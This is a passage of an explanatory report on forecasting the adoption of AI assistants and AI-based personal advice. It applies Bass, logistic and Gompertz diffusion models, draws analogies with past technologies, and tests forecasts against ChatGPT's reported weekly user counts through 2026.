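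Lilien and colleagues say that four observations are enough to run a nonlinear regression, but estimates from data that stop before the peak can be badly biased. They suggest taking the ceiling from another source, such as a survey of people's long-term intentions, and estimating only *p* and *q* from the adoption data. For AI advice, this would mean asking people who have never sought it whether they can imagine doing so. Their answers would be unreliable, but readers could see where the forecast's ceiling came from and dispute it.

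### Forecasting before there are any users

If a product has no adoption history, forecasters borrow *p* and *q* from products that seem similar. *DIRECTV* describes a 1992 pre-launch forecast for a satellite television service. The researchers took the parameters partly from what potential customers said they would do and partly from "guessing by analogy". They judged the forecast "quite good" against actual subscriptions from 1994 to 1999.

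Most of the available adoption histories are of successful products, so a forecast based on them will be too optimistic on average. Lilien and colleagues call this a success bias and recommend allowing for the probability of failure, though little is known about the sales patterns of failed products. The problem is milder when forecasting the use of AI assistants, since about half of American adults already use them, but it remains serious when forecasting reliance on them, which might never spread beyond a minority.

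It helps to combine borrowed values with new data as they arrive. Sultan and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method in which the forecaster starts from the averages for earlier products and moves towards the new product's own estimates as these become more precise. The time between a product's development and its launch can improve the starting point. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that consumer durables with a longer gap tended to have a lower *p* and a later peak. Taking the gap into account significantly improved forecasts early in a product's life.

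The forecaster also has to choose a starting date for the curve. Muller and Peres cite a study of 31 successful American product categories, in which those introduced after the Second World War took an average of six years to "take off", meaning that slow early sales gave way to rapid growth. Across all the categories, average penetration at take-off was 1.7% of the market potential. A Bass curve with average coefficients passes 1.7% after about six months. Because the curve has no long period of slow sales at the beginning, starting it when a product is invented can put the forecast off by years. For AI advice, the release of ChatGPT is a more sensible starting date than the first chatbots of the 1960s, though few people may have thought to ask it for personal advice in its first month.

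### Logistic and Gompertz curves

Two simpler S-curves are common alternatives. The logistic curve is the Bass model with *p* set to zero, so all adoption comes from imitation and the forecaster has to start with some existing adopters. It is symmetrical, and its growth peaks when adoption reaches 50% of the ceiling. The Gompertz curve, *F*(*t*) = exp(−*b*e^(−*ct*)), where *b* and *c* are constants to be estimated, is asymmetrical. Its growth peaks at about 37% of the ceiling and then tails off slowly.

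The choice of curve matters most when growth has just begun to slow. Suppose new adoptions peak when 20% of adults have adopted. The ceiling would then be 40% of adults on a logistic curve, 43% on a Bass curve with the average coefficients, and 54% on a Gompertz curve. All three could fit the data up to that point about equally well, so it is safer to fit several curves and report the spread than to pick the one with the best fit.

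### Price, marketing and new generations

It is surprising that the Bass model fits as well as it does, because it ignores price and advertising. Bass, Trichy Krishnan and Dipak Jain addressed this in 1994 with the generalized Bass model, which multiplies the chance of adopting by a term for marketing:

*f*(*t*) / [1 − *F*(*t*)] = [*p* + *qF*(*t*)] × *x*(*t*)

If nothing changes, *x* is 1. A price cut or more advertising raises it. DecisionPro's *Bass Forecasting Tutorial*, a guide to commercial forecasting software, gives typical coefficients of 1.0 to 2.0 for price and 0.3 to 1.0 for advertising. With a price coefficient of 1.5, a 20% price cut would raise *x* to 1.3 for that period, so adoption would progress as far in one year as it otherwise would in 1.3 years. If the price falls by the same percentage every year, *x* stays constant and is absorbed into *p* and *q*, so the original model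 can fit without it.

This is hard to apply to AI assistants. ChatGPT has had a free version since its launch, so for most users there is no price to cut. The closest equivalents are looser limits on free use, advertising campaigns, and decisions to put an assistant into a phone or search engine that people already have. A forecaster could represent such a decision as a temporary rise in *x*, but would have to guess its size. Muller and Peres also report the criticism that marketing affects the model only when it changes, so a permanently cheap product gets no lasting advantage over an expensive one. Finally, *x* affects only the speed of adoption. The generalized model keeps the ceiling fixed, even though free access would raise it by bringing in any people who would never have paid.

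The Norton-Bass model, which John Norton and Bass published in 1987, deals with products that come in generations, such as computer chips. The older generation follows an ordinary Bass curve until a newer one appears and begins to take its users. Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the Bass curves of the older and newer generations, each starting at its own launch, and let *m*₁ be the older generation's ceiling. The newer generation also appeals to *m*₂ people who would never have adopted the older one. Then

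users of the older generation = *m*₁*F*₁(1 − *F*₂)

users of the newer generation = *F*₂(*m*₂ + *m*₁*F*₁)

Suppose that *m*₁ is 600, *m*₂ is 200, *F*₁ has reached 80% and *F*₂ has reached 30%. The older generation would have had 480 users by itself, but 30% of them, or 144, have upgraded, which leaves 336. The newer generation has 204 users, the 144 who upgraded and 60 who are new to the product.

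Most people who use AI assistants never decide to upgrade, because the developer replaces the model behind the app for them, so a switch that took years with computer chips can take a day. *m*₂ is still useful. Here it is the number of people who would ask this year's chatbot about a lump in their neck but would not have asked last year's. Norton and Bass found that their model worked best if *p* and *q* stayed the same across generations while the market grew. If that holds for AI, better models will increase the number of people who eventually use it for advice without changing *p* and *q*. But the evidence is mixed. Muller and Peres describe several studies that agree and a couple that don't. They also describe a study of 12 product categories in which later generations took off sooner, apparently because time had passed and not because the product was a new generation.

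### Assumptions that AI assistants strain

Bass treated the ceiling as fixed, but the ceiling for advice use rises as assistant use grows, because people need an assistant before they can ask it for advice. Lilien and colleagues give a similar example from the 1990s, when multimedia software could spread only as fast as computers powerful enough to run it. One remedy is to let the ceiling rise with assistant use. If at most 80% of assistant users would ever ask for personal advice (an invented figure), the ceiling is 39% of American adults at the current 49% assistant use, and it rises to 48% if assistant use reaches 60%.

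The model also assumes that the product's value stays the same over time. But assistants have improved a great deal since 2022, and their reputation could change quickly in either direction. The model further assumes that adopters only encourage others to adopt. If a man follows a chatbot's advice about his tax bill, receives a penalty and tells everyone at work, he still counts towards *F* like any satisfied user, which raises the model's estimate of how likely his colleagues are to adopt.

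The Bass model also treats everyone as influencing everyone else equally. *Too Human to Model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2025) describes a version that drops this assumption by simulating individuals. Each simulated person has a fixed chance of adopting in any year because of the mass media, and another chance that depends on how many of their contacts have adopted. Adoption can then be nearly complete in one circle of friends before it has begun in another. To use this version, the forecaster needs to know, or invent, who is connected to whom.

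The requirement that each person adopts only once is hard to meet. The supervisor in Leeds asked a chatbot about a job offer in June, but she might not mention her health to one for another two years, and it's unclear whether that would be a second adoption. Counting only a person's first request technically meets the requirement, but it measures something much weaker than a habit. Jeyaraj and Sabherwal raise a similar objection to an early study of email, which counted the mailboxes that people opened at least twice in a week. The same person could be an adopter one week and a non-adopter the next, as with weekly active users today.

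Finally, nobody in the Bass model ever leaves. Muller and Peres observe that researchers have generally modelled services as if they were durable goods, and that only a few studies have included customers who quit. A simple extension shows how much this could matter. Let *F* now stand for current users as a share of the ceiling, and suppose that a share *d* of them stop each year and become potential adopters again. Use levels off when as many people are joining as leaving:

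(*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*) = *dF*

With the average coefficients, current use levels off at 76% of the ceiling if 10% of users leave each year, and at 54% if 20% leave. A forecaster who fitted the ordinary Bass model to the 20% case would probably mistake that plateau for the ceiling and conclude that the other 46% had never wanted AI advice, when in the long run nearly all of them would have tried it and stopped.

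## What do the adoption curves of smartphones and social apps suggest?

After reaching half the US population, personal computers, the internet, social media and smartphones all kept spreading for years, by 3 to 7 percentage points a year. If AI chatbot use grows at a similar rate from 49% in February 2026, between 62% and 76% of American adults will use a chatbot by early 2030. These curves are much less useful for predicting how many people will ask a chatbot for personal advice, because they measure how many people had a product, not what they used it for.

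### How forecasting by analogy works

Forecasting by analogy means choosing products that resemble the new one, lining up their adoption curves with its own, and using what happened to them next as the forecast. The pre-launch forecast for satellite television also relied on similar products, but it borrowed their Bass coefficients. Using the curves directly is cruder, though it doesn't require adoption to follow any particular equation.

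One way to compare adoption curves is to start each at its product's launch, which shows whether the newcomer is ahead of or behind earlier products at the same age. Another is to start each curve when the product reached the newcomer's current penetration, say 50%. This avoids arguments about launch dates, but it ignores how quickly each product reached 50%, which probably helps predict its later growth.

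The forecaster can then use the spread between the curves as a range, though not a very safe one. Suppose a new product is comparable to four past ones, so that each of the five is equally likely to be the fastest or the slowest. The new product then has a one in five chance of being the fastest and a one in five chance of being the slowest. It will therefore fall outside the range of the four past products 40% of the time, even if the forecaster chose them well.

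### Four American curves

| Technology | Population | Share who owned or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | Aged 18 to 64 | 20% in 1984, about 40% in 1993, 66% in 2001, 70% in 2003 |
| Internet | All ages | 20% in 1997, 60% in 2002, 75% in 2015, about 90% in 2021 |
| Social media | Adults | 5% in March 2005, 11% in August 2006, 21% in May 2008, 42% in December 2009, 50% in 2011, 65% in 2015, 72% around 2020 |
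| Smartphones | Adults | 35% in May 2011, 51% in January 2013, 59% in December 2014, 69% in November 2015, 77% in November 2016, 81% in February 2019, 85% in February 2021, 91% in June 2024, 91% in June 2026 |

The smartphone figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026). Pew switched from phone interviews to web and mail forms between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, so part of the rise in those years may come from the change in method. Pew also first asked about smartphones four years after the first iPhone, so the series begins at 35% and misses the slow early part of the curve.

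For social media, the early figures come from an older Pew Research Center fact sheet, and the halfway mark comes from Pew's *65% of online adults use social networking sites* (2011). Perrin's *Social Media Usage* (2015) gives the 65% for 2015 and also gives 7% for 2005, which is probably an average of that year's surveys. The figures for computers and the internet come from research by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, which the next part describes. Pew's *Internet use* has 59% of adults online in 2002, almost the same as their 60%.

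When adoption was near 50%, social media rose from 50% to 65% in four years, and the internet rose from 52% to 59% in two years in Pew's series. Computers rose from 40% to 66% in about eight years. All three gained between 3 and 4 percentage points a year. Smartphones grew faster, from 51% to 77% in a little under four years, or nearly 7 points a year. Adding four years of growth at these rates to 49% gives the range of 62 to 76%.

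Social media use leveled off at a little over 70% of adults, while smartphone ownership has stayed at 91% for three surveys in a row. As with hybrid corn, early growth did not show where adoption would level off, so these analogies are mainly a guide to the pace of AI adoption over the next few years.

### Generative AI against the PC and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) makes the most careful comparison of this kind. In 1984 the US government's monthly labour survey asked people "Do you directly use a computer for your job?" and the same about home. The economists asked a national online sample of people aged 18 to 64 nearly identical questions about generative AI, so the answers are about as comparable as answers forty years apart can be.

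Economists compared the adoption of the PC, the internet and generative AI by time since launch. They dated the mass-market computer to the IBM PC in August 1981, the internet to April 1995, when the US government opened it to commercial traffic, and generative AI to ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their first surveys, in late 2024, found that nearly 40% of people used generative AI. The internet took about five years to reach that level and the PC about twelve, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), a summary by the same economists.

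The launch dates are debatable. The Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make PC adoption look even slower. People also used the internet before 1995. In a footnote, Bick and colleagues say they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. But no plausible date for the PC would reverse the result, and the internet's launch date would have to be about three years later for its adoption to match AI's pace.

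Nearly all of AI's lead over the PC came from use outside work. At work, adoption was similar, with 27% of workers using generative AI after two years and 25% using a computer after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% for generative AI and 5% for computers. The economists think cost is a likely reason, since a home computer was expensive and ChatGPT was free. Use outside work is the more relevant comparison for personal advice, because people presumably seek most of it on their own time.

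The economists have repeated the survey every quarter, with about 5,000 people each time. In the latest wave, from May 2026, 61.8% were using generative AI for any purpose, up from 44.6% in August 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). Use outside work rose from 36.0% to 54.8% (companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*). The overall figure is higher than Pew's 49% partly because the survey excludes people over 64 and covers image generators as well as chatbots.

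| Survey wave | Any use | Use outside work |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 36.0% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Early 2025 | 48.0% | 41.9% |
| Spring 2025 | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 48.6% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 49.7% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 51.3% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 54.8% |

That is about 10 points a year, faster than smartphones at a similar level. That pace can't last until 2030, because it would take the share to nearly 100%, but it favours the upper end of the range from the older technologies. Growth has not clearly slowed yet. The quarterly gains run from 1.4 to 3.9 points, but with samples of this size, chance alone could easily move a single quarter's gain by 2 points.

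Comparing figures across versions of the survey is riskier. The working paper put use in late 2024 at just under 40%, while the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 45% for the same period. That revision is as large as six months of growth. The 45% figure includes occasional users, although Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of users now use the tools every week and about a quarter every day.

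### The race to one billion users

Companies and journalists prefer a simpler comparison, the time each product took to reach a billion users. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compiled the times below from company announcements, court filings and leaked documents.

| Product | Months to one billion | Users counted | Counted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 20 | Monthly | September 2023 |
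| Gemini | About 41 | Monthly | March 2023, as Bard |
| ChatGPT | About 44 | Weekly | November 2022 |
| TikTok | 49 | Monthly | September 2017, outside China |
| Instagram | 92 | Monthly | October 2010 |
| Facebook | 103 | Monthly | February 2004, at Harvard only |

The order depends on counting choices that have little to do with how much people wanted each product. Facebook's time starts when only Harvard students could join. Counting from September 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, cuts its time to 72 months and puts it ahead of Instagram. TikTok's time starts after the launch of Douyin, the Chinese version of the app. Its user count also includes people who came from Musical.ly, an older app that merged into it in 2018. Counting from the launch of either Douyin or Musical.ly would make TikTok look slower.

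Weekly and monthly counts aren't comparable, because a monthly count also includes people who don't use the product every week. ChatGPT's monthly total must therefore have reached a billion before its weekly total did. The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated it at 1.1 billion in May 2026, about 42 months after launch, so on a monthly count ChatGPT was at least roughly level with Gemini and may have been well ahead. Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million that month, when Google's own figure was 900 million.

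Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months mostly because Meta put it inside WhatsApp and Instagram, which billions of people already had. Google likewise built Gemini into Android phones, so neither company had to persuade anyone to download an app. A monthly user is anyone who used the assistant at least once that month, so the total is weak evidence that people would take a problem to it. Meta hasn't given a new total since May 2025.

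Roughly 2.5 billion people were online in 2012, when Facebook passed a billion users, and about 6 billion are online now. Facebook's first billion was about 40% of internet users, while ChatGPT's was about a sixth. Comparing how quickly products reached a billion users therefore makes recent ones look more popular than they are, and forecasters should use shares of a population wherever those figures exist.

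### Where the analogies break down

Smartphones cost hundreds of dollars and needed fast mobile networks, both of which slowed adoption. AI assistants work on devices and networks people already have, which probably explains some of their faster start. But people who buy a phone have a strong reason to keep using it, while a free chatbot is easy to drop. Pew's series also counts everyone who owns a smartphone, regardless of how often they use it.

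Smartphones had another advantage over chatbots, because people already owned phones that they periodically had to replace. In May 2011, 35% of adults owned a smartphone and 83% had a mobile phone of some kind. Most new smartphone owners were therefore replacing a phone they used every day, when it had worn out or the contract had ended, and shops stocked fewer and fewer of the alternatives. Someone who currently takes her problems to her sister has no regular occasion to choose a replacement.

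Social apps resemble chatbots more closely in price and in how people get them. The difference is that a social app is nearly useless to its first user and becomes more valuable as her friends join, while an advisor works just as well if nobody she knows has one. This cuts both ways for a forecast. A chatbot doesn't need a critical mass of friends before it is worth opening, so it can grow quickly from the first day. But once a circle of friends is on Facebook, leaving means losing touch with them, and nothing similar holds people to a chatbot whose advice has disappointed them. (People may still copy one another's use of AI, but that is a separate mechanism from the product becoming more useful.)

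Pew's social media series also covers a whole category, and individual apps did much worse than the category. Twitter's reported monthly users peaked at about 336 million in early 2018, according to The News in Data, and the company later stopped publishing the figure. A forecast of AI advice also covers a category, so ChatGPT could lose half its users to Gemini without changing the number of people who ask an AI whether to take a job.

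### Products that stalled

All four curves in the American table show products that succeeded, so forecasts based on them can be far too high. Suppose ten products reach 27% of adults, a reasonable single estimate for the use of AI for advice today. Four then rise to 80%, and six stop at 35%. A forecaster who knows only the four successes will predict 80%, but the average outcome is 53%. She is quite likely to know only the successes, because few pollsters track a stalled product for twenty years.

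Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* shows how the choice of products affects a real forecast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, examined the adoption histories of American household technologies, from electricity to microwaves, and included only technologies that had passed 70% of households. The time these took to reach 70% fell from about 40 years for technologies introduced around 1900 to about 17 years for those introduced around 2000. Extended to 2022, the trend implied that ChatGPT would take about 8 years to reach 10% adoption and 13 years to reach 70%.

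ChatGPT spread much faster than this forecast. Epoch AI estimates from website traffic that 10% of Americans were using it weekly in just under two years. The survey by Bick and colleagues suggests adoption was even faster, since 19% of working-age adults in late 2024 had used ChatGPT in the previous week. Epoch AI acknowledges that excluding products that fell short of 70% introduces a selection bias, and gives the waffle iron as an example of something not everyone has, but says this doesn't substantially change its conclusions. That is fair for the speed of early adoption, where the forecast was far too slow anyway. But the sample can't be used to predict whether a product will reach 70% at all, because it contains only products that did.

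Voice assistants are the stalled products most like an AI life advisor. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and by 2017 nearly half of American adults used a voice assistant, mostly on their phones. Voice assistants were free, answered questions and came on a device people already owned, yet most people kept using them for a few small jobs, such as setting timers, playing music and checking the weather. Amazon launched the Echo, its first smart speaker, in 2014. Smart speakers spread quickly to about a third of Americans by the early 2020s and then levelled off.

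Siri could not discuss a job offer, so people may have kept to timers because timers were what worked. If so, the plateau is not evidence of how willing they are to confide in a machine. A chatbot that can hold that conversation removes the limit. The plateau is still relevant to chatbots because having an assistant on nearly every phone for years did not by itself lead people to ask it harder questions.

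Google+ shows that default placement can produce a large user count without much use. Google launched this rival to Facebook in 2011, steered people to it from Gmail and YouTube, and soon reported hundreds of millions of users. When the company announced in 2018 that it would close the consumer version, it said that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. A forecast of social habits based on the user count would have been badly wrong. Meta AI's billion users may be much more engaged, but the user count alone doesn't show whether they are.

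About half of adults use chatbots, which is above the level at which smart speakers stalled. Advice use is around 27% and has not passed that level, so leaving failed products out of the comparison matters much more for forecasting it.

### Which curve suits which stage

The internet is probably the best single analogue for the share of people who use an AI assistant at all. It was also a general-purpose tool that people used at work and at home, and after rising quickly to 60% adoption, it took another thirteen years to reach 75%. Smartphone adoption is a sensible basis for a high-end forecast, since AI assistants are cheaper to start using and have so far grown faster at the same level of adoption.

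Social apps are a better guide than smartphones to weekly chatbot use. They are free, people open them out of habit, and their active-user counts can fall, whereas phone ownership rarely does. Compared with social apps, a chatbot should gain users faster at first and lose them more easily later, because its usefulness doesn't depend on a person's friends using it too.

For advice use, the relevant quantity is the conversion rate, meaning the share of chatbot users who ask for personal advice. Smartphones are an optimistic precedent. In May 2011, 42% of Americans with a mobile phone had a smartphone, and by November 2015, 76% did. The 2011 figure is close to the low end of the 41 to 71% of chatbot users who now ask for personal advice. Voice assistants are the pessimistic precedent, since nearly everyone has one but hardly anyone comes to ask it serious questions. Early use of the internet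 to look up symptoms or manage money might be a better analogue than either, since it also required trusting a familiar machine with something private.

Recent evidence on AI use at work gives some support to the optimistic version. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that experienced users apply generative AI to more of their tasks, and that influences that pushed people to adopt it at work also predicted use outside work. They suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn the tool and then try it on other things. If that is right, conversion should rise as today's users gain experience, even if few new users arrive. They also describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Adoption rates are above 20% in four out of five occupations, but they are above 70% in only one in six occupations and for no single work task.

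None of these curves measures reliance. The closest measure in Pew's data is the share of adults who depend on a smartphone for internet access because they have no home broadband. That share rose from 8% in 2013 to 20% in 2018, then fell, and has been 15% or 16% since 2021, while smartphone ownership climbed to 91%. It is also higher among people with fewer alternatives, at 29% in households with incomes under $30,000 and 7% in those with $100,000 or more. Reliance on AI advice could follow the same pattern, with the heaviest use among people who can't easily see a doctor or pay a lawyer. Its growth would then depend as much on the price and availability of human advice as on what AI companies do.

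## How well do these curves predict ChatGPT's growth?

These curves predict ChatGPT's growth poorly when their ceiling is estimated from a few recent user counts. A logistic curve fitted to the counts OpenAI announced up to February 2026 levels off at 940 to 980 million weekly users. ChatGPT passed that level by August, and in late September OpenAI announced 1.2 billion. Bass curves with borrowed coefficients came much closer to the September figure, although their ceilings differ by a factor of two. All these forecasts cover assistant use for any purpose, because OpenAI publishes no comparable series for personal advice.

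### OpenAI's weekly user counts

OpenAI announces a round number for ChatGPT's weekly users every few months. The News in Data puts the count at 100 million within a year of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. OpenAI then announced 400 million in February 2025. The count had passed 700 million by the end of July, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, though OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gave 700 million in September. OpenAI announced 800 million that October. An AFP story, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), gives 900 million for late February 2026. At a press briefing around the start of December, OpenAI gave the latest figure of more than 1.2 billion, including over 100 million paying users, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* from DoNews, a Chinese technology site citing Bloomberg.

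| Date | Weekly users | Growth per month since the previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | | The News in Data |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 8.9% | OpenAI announcement |
| End of July 2025 | 700 million | 10.6% | Radar Digital |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 6.1% | OpenAI announcement |
| Late February 2026 | 900 million | 2.5% | BNN Bloomberg |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | About 2% | The News in Data |
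| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | 10 to 12% | The News in Data |
| Early December 2026 | Over 1.2 billion | Unclear | DoNews |

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later count to the earlier one, divided by the number of months between them. For small changes, this is almost the same as ordinary percentage growth, and it makes the logistic curve easy to work with by hand.

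### A forecast from February 2026

Imagine a forecaster at the end of February 2026 who has the counts of 400, 800 and 900 million and wants to know where ChatGPT will level off. Growth has slowed sharply, so she reaches for a logistic curve. If *N* is the number of users, *K* the ceiling and *r* the growth rate when hardly anyone has joined, the curve assumes that

growth per month = *r*(1 − *N*/*K*)

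Plotted against the number of users, growth therefore falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the ceiling. Two growth rates are enough to draw the line:

- From 400 to 800 million, growth was ln(2) / 7.5 months = 9.2% a month, at an average of 600 million users.
- From 800 to 900 million, growth was ln(1.125) / 4.7 months = 2.5% a month, at an average of 850 million users.

The growth rate fell by 6.7 percentage points while the average number of users rose by 250 million, a drop of 2.7 points for every 100 million users. At that pace, the remaining 2.5 points would be gone after roughly another 90 million users, which puts the ceiling at about 940 million. Counting whole calendar months instead of days (eight months, then four) gives growth rates of 8.7% and 2.9% and a ceiling of 980 million. These estimates use average user numbers as a shortcut, but solving the logistic equation exactly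 gives nearly the same ceilings, 946 and 980 million.

By this forecast, ChatGPT was 92 to 95% of the way to its ceiling and would have about 940 to 960 million weekly users in late September. OpenAI's figure was about a quarter higher.

She could have spotted the problem in advance by running the curves backwards. They imply that ChatGPT had between 11 and 18 million weekly users in November 2023, when it had about 100 million. Growth also hadn't slowed steadily as the user base expanded. It averaged about 9% a month from November 2023 to February 2025, and about 9% a month again from then until October. The predicted ceiling depended on a single slow period of less than five months.

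Small choices also changed the forecast a lot. She could reasonably have started from the 700 million of July 2025, because recent data are more relevant. The same arithmetic would then give a ceiling of 920 million if she counted days and 1.05 billion if she counted whole months, even though the data on ChatGPT's popularity would be the same.

### What other methods would have predicted

Fitting several curves and reporting the spread would have been of limited help. A Gompertz curve, which slows down more gradually, levels off at between 967 million and 1.02 billion when it passes through the same three counts.

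Using the average Bass coefficients for older products gives a very different forecast. The curve starts at ChatGPT's launch, and its ceiling, the eventual number of users, is set so that the curve passes through 900 million in February 2026. With *p* at 0.03 and *q* at 0.38, 16.9% of eventual users would have joined by then, so the ceiling is 900 million / 0.169, or 5.3 billion. With *q* at 0.8, it is 2.7 billion.

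| Forecast made in February 2026 | Ceiling | Early August (about 1 billion announced) | Late September (1.2 billion announced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, through three counts | 946 to 980 million | 934 to 955 million | 939 to 963 million |
| Gompertz, through three counts | 967 million to 1.02 billion | 944 to 966 million | 951 to 979 million |
| Straight line at 21 million users a month | None | 1.01 billion | 1.05 billion |
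| Bass, *q* = 0.38 | 5.3 billion | 1.09 billion | 1.16 billion |
| Bass, *q* = 0.8 | 2.7 billion | 1.14 billion | 1.23 billion |

In August the straight line was almost exactly right, and even the logistic curve was closer than either Bass curve. Seven or eight weeks later, the Bass curves were within 4% and all the other forecasts were too low. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether the figures announced in August and September measure the same thing, which is somewhat uncertain.

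The two Bass curves also show that an accurate short-range forecast is poor evidence that a curve's ceiling is right. They differ by only 70 million users in September 2026, but their ceilings differ by 2.6 billion. The higher ceiling would require most people now online to use ChatGPT every week. Neither calculation accounts for people who quit.

### Why fitted ceilings sit close to the latest count

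Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found errors like the logistic forecast's when they fitted the Bass model to data on twelve innovations. The estimated ceiling was often close to the number of adopters in the last period of data, and it rose when they added later periods. On average, a 10% increase in observed penetration went with a ceiling about 5% higher, a *q* about 10% lower and a *p* about 15% higher.

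To check whether the estimates drifted because the Bass model is wrong for those products, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated data that followed the model exactly, apart from random noise. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts. In conditions like those of real marketing data, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low and *q* 30% too high. The bias depended on the amount of noise, the number of observations and how far the data stopped short of the true ceiling.

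The underlying problem is that quite different combinations of values fit the data almost equally well, which statisticians call ill-conditioning. While the number of users, *N*, is small compared with the ceiling, *K*, the term *N*/*K* in the logistic equation is close to zero, so doubling *K* barely changes the predicted growth. The data begin to narrow the range of plausible ceilings only when growth slows because few potential users are left. But growth can also slow for other reasons, such as a stronger rival or a dull season, and the equation includes no cause of slowing except the ceiling.

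Raising the estimated ceiling isn't a reliable way to correct for the bias. *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, a later study of the same problem, found that the estimates can drift in opposite directions depending on how skewed the adoption curve is. If 940 to 980 million is 20% too low, the true ceiling is about 1.2 billion, which matches the September count, but the match is probably luck, and ChatGPT's count may keep rising. Making the equation more flexible doesn't solve the problem either. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters in an analysis of six innovations, the estimates became less stable.

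*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, describes the same tendency of logistic fits to flatten as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. It recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling, which usually means giving recent data more weight. For ChatGPT, giving recent data more weight could have lowered the ceiling instead, because growth was slower in the recent data. Starting the fit at July 2025 and counting time in days gave the lowest ceiling of all.

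Adding the later counts doesn't fix the logistic forecast. Between February and late September 2026, ChatGPT grew by an average of 4.1% a month, up from 2.5% in the preceding months. The forecast's ceiling is the user count at which growth falls to zero, but a line through those two rates rises as users increase, so it gives no ceiling.

### How many observations are enough?

A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three observations are enough to draw one, but they don't reveal where it will level off. *Forecasting s-curves is hard* (2020) quotes the researcher Constance Crozier on the temptation to conclude that they do. A curve fitted to three observations passes exactly through all of them, which leaves no errors from which to estimate how uncertain that level is.

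More observations help less if they all come from the same part of the curve. *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) describes an experiment with artificial data. When all the points lay to the left of the midpoint, the fitting procedure could fail completely or return a wide range of answers. Generating more points narrowed the range when the procedure worked, but didn't make it work more often. A few points spread across the whole curve were better than many at one end.

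The biologist Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to the thirteen US censuses from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population could not exceed 197 million, according to *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022). The country passed that figure in the 1960s. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling has to be twice the population at its halfway point, and Pearl's data stopped just before that point. The paper calculates that Pearl's parameters would have predicted 317 million people for 2020 with a different growth curve that has no fixed upper limit. The census that year counted about 331 million.

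A common rule is to distrust any ceiling estimated before the midpoint. *Forecasting* reports that some researchers hold this view, and describes a study that tabulated the expected uncertainty based on the share of the curve covered by data, the error in each observation and the confidence level. Such rules are sensible but hard to apply while adoption is under way, because the forecaster has to know where the midpoint is. In February 2026 the logistic fit put the midpoint at 470 to 490 million users, which ChatGPT had passed in 2025, so the fit looked reliable by this rule. But if the ceiling is really 2.7 billion, ChatGPT still hasn't reached the midpoint.

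So no number of observations guarantees a stable fit. For ChatGPT, several refits about six months apart that gave roughly the same ceiling would be more reassuring. So far, the estimates have gone from a ceiling of under a billion to no ceiling.

### Slumps in the middle of adoption

Sales of many new products fall partway through their spread and then recover. *Riding the Saddle* (Goldenberg, Libai and Muller, 2002) found this saddle-shaped pattern in a third to a half of the consumer electronics cases it examined. In those cases, sales reached an initial peak, dropped too far and for too long to be random variation, and eventually exceeded the first peak.

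One explanation for a saddle, a temporary dip in sales, divides buyers into an early market and a main market that adopt at different speeds. Enthusiasts buy quickly, and their purchases start to fall before ordinary buyers become interested, so total sales dip. In simulations where the two groups communicated little, more than half of the products had a saddle, compared with fewer than 5% when people communicated across the groups almost as much as within them.

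Chandrasekaran and Tellis (2011), in *Getting a grip on the saddle*, tested rival explanations for saddles on ten products in 19 countries and found 148 saddles. The average saddle began nine years after sales took off, at 30% penetration. Sales fell by 29% at the lowest point and took eight years to return to their former peak. For information and entertainment products, the evidence supported two explanations, a gap between groups of buyers and new generations of technology. For kitchen and laundry appliances, it supported recessions rather than the gap between buyers.

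ChatGPT's growth looks like a much shorter saddle. It gained about 53 million weekly users a month between February and October 2025, then about 20 million a month until August 2026, and then more than 100 million a month until late September. The slow period lasted ten months rather than eight years, and the drop in monthly gains was more than twice as deep as the average. The comparison is loose because ChatGPT's figures are net gains in current users, while the saddle describes sales. A month in which 60 million people join and 40 million leave shows the same net gain as one in which 20 million join and nobody leaves.

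Forecasters also can't use these studies to estimate how likely a slump is to end, because both define a saddle as a slump that sales recovered from, which excludes products that never recovered. In February 2026, the research was a good reason to give recovery a substantial probability, but not a basis for choosing a specific number.

### What may have restarted growth

New features could plausibly explain the upturn, but the timing is weak evidence for this. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in early July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg, and by then also offered ChatGPT Work, which can operate other applications. The upturn came weeks after the July release, and there were also releases during the slow period. OpenAI releases something new so often that a launch would have preceded almost any upturn.

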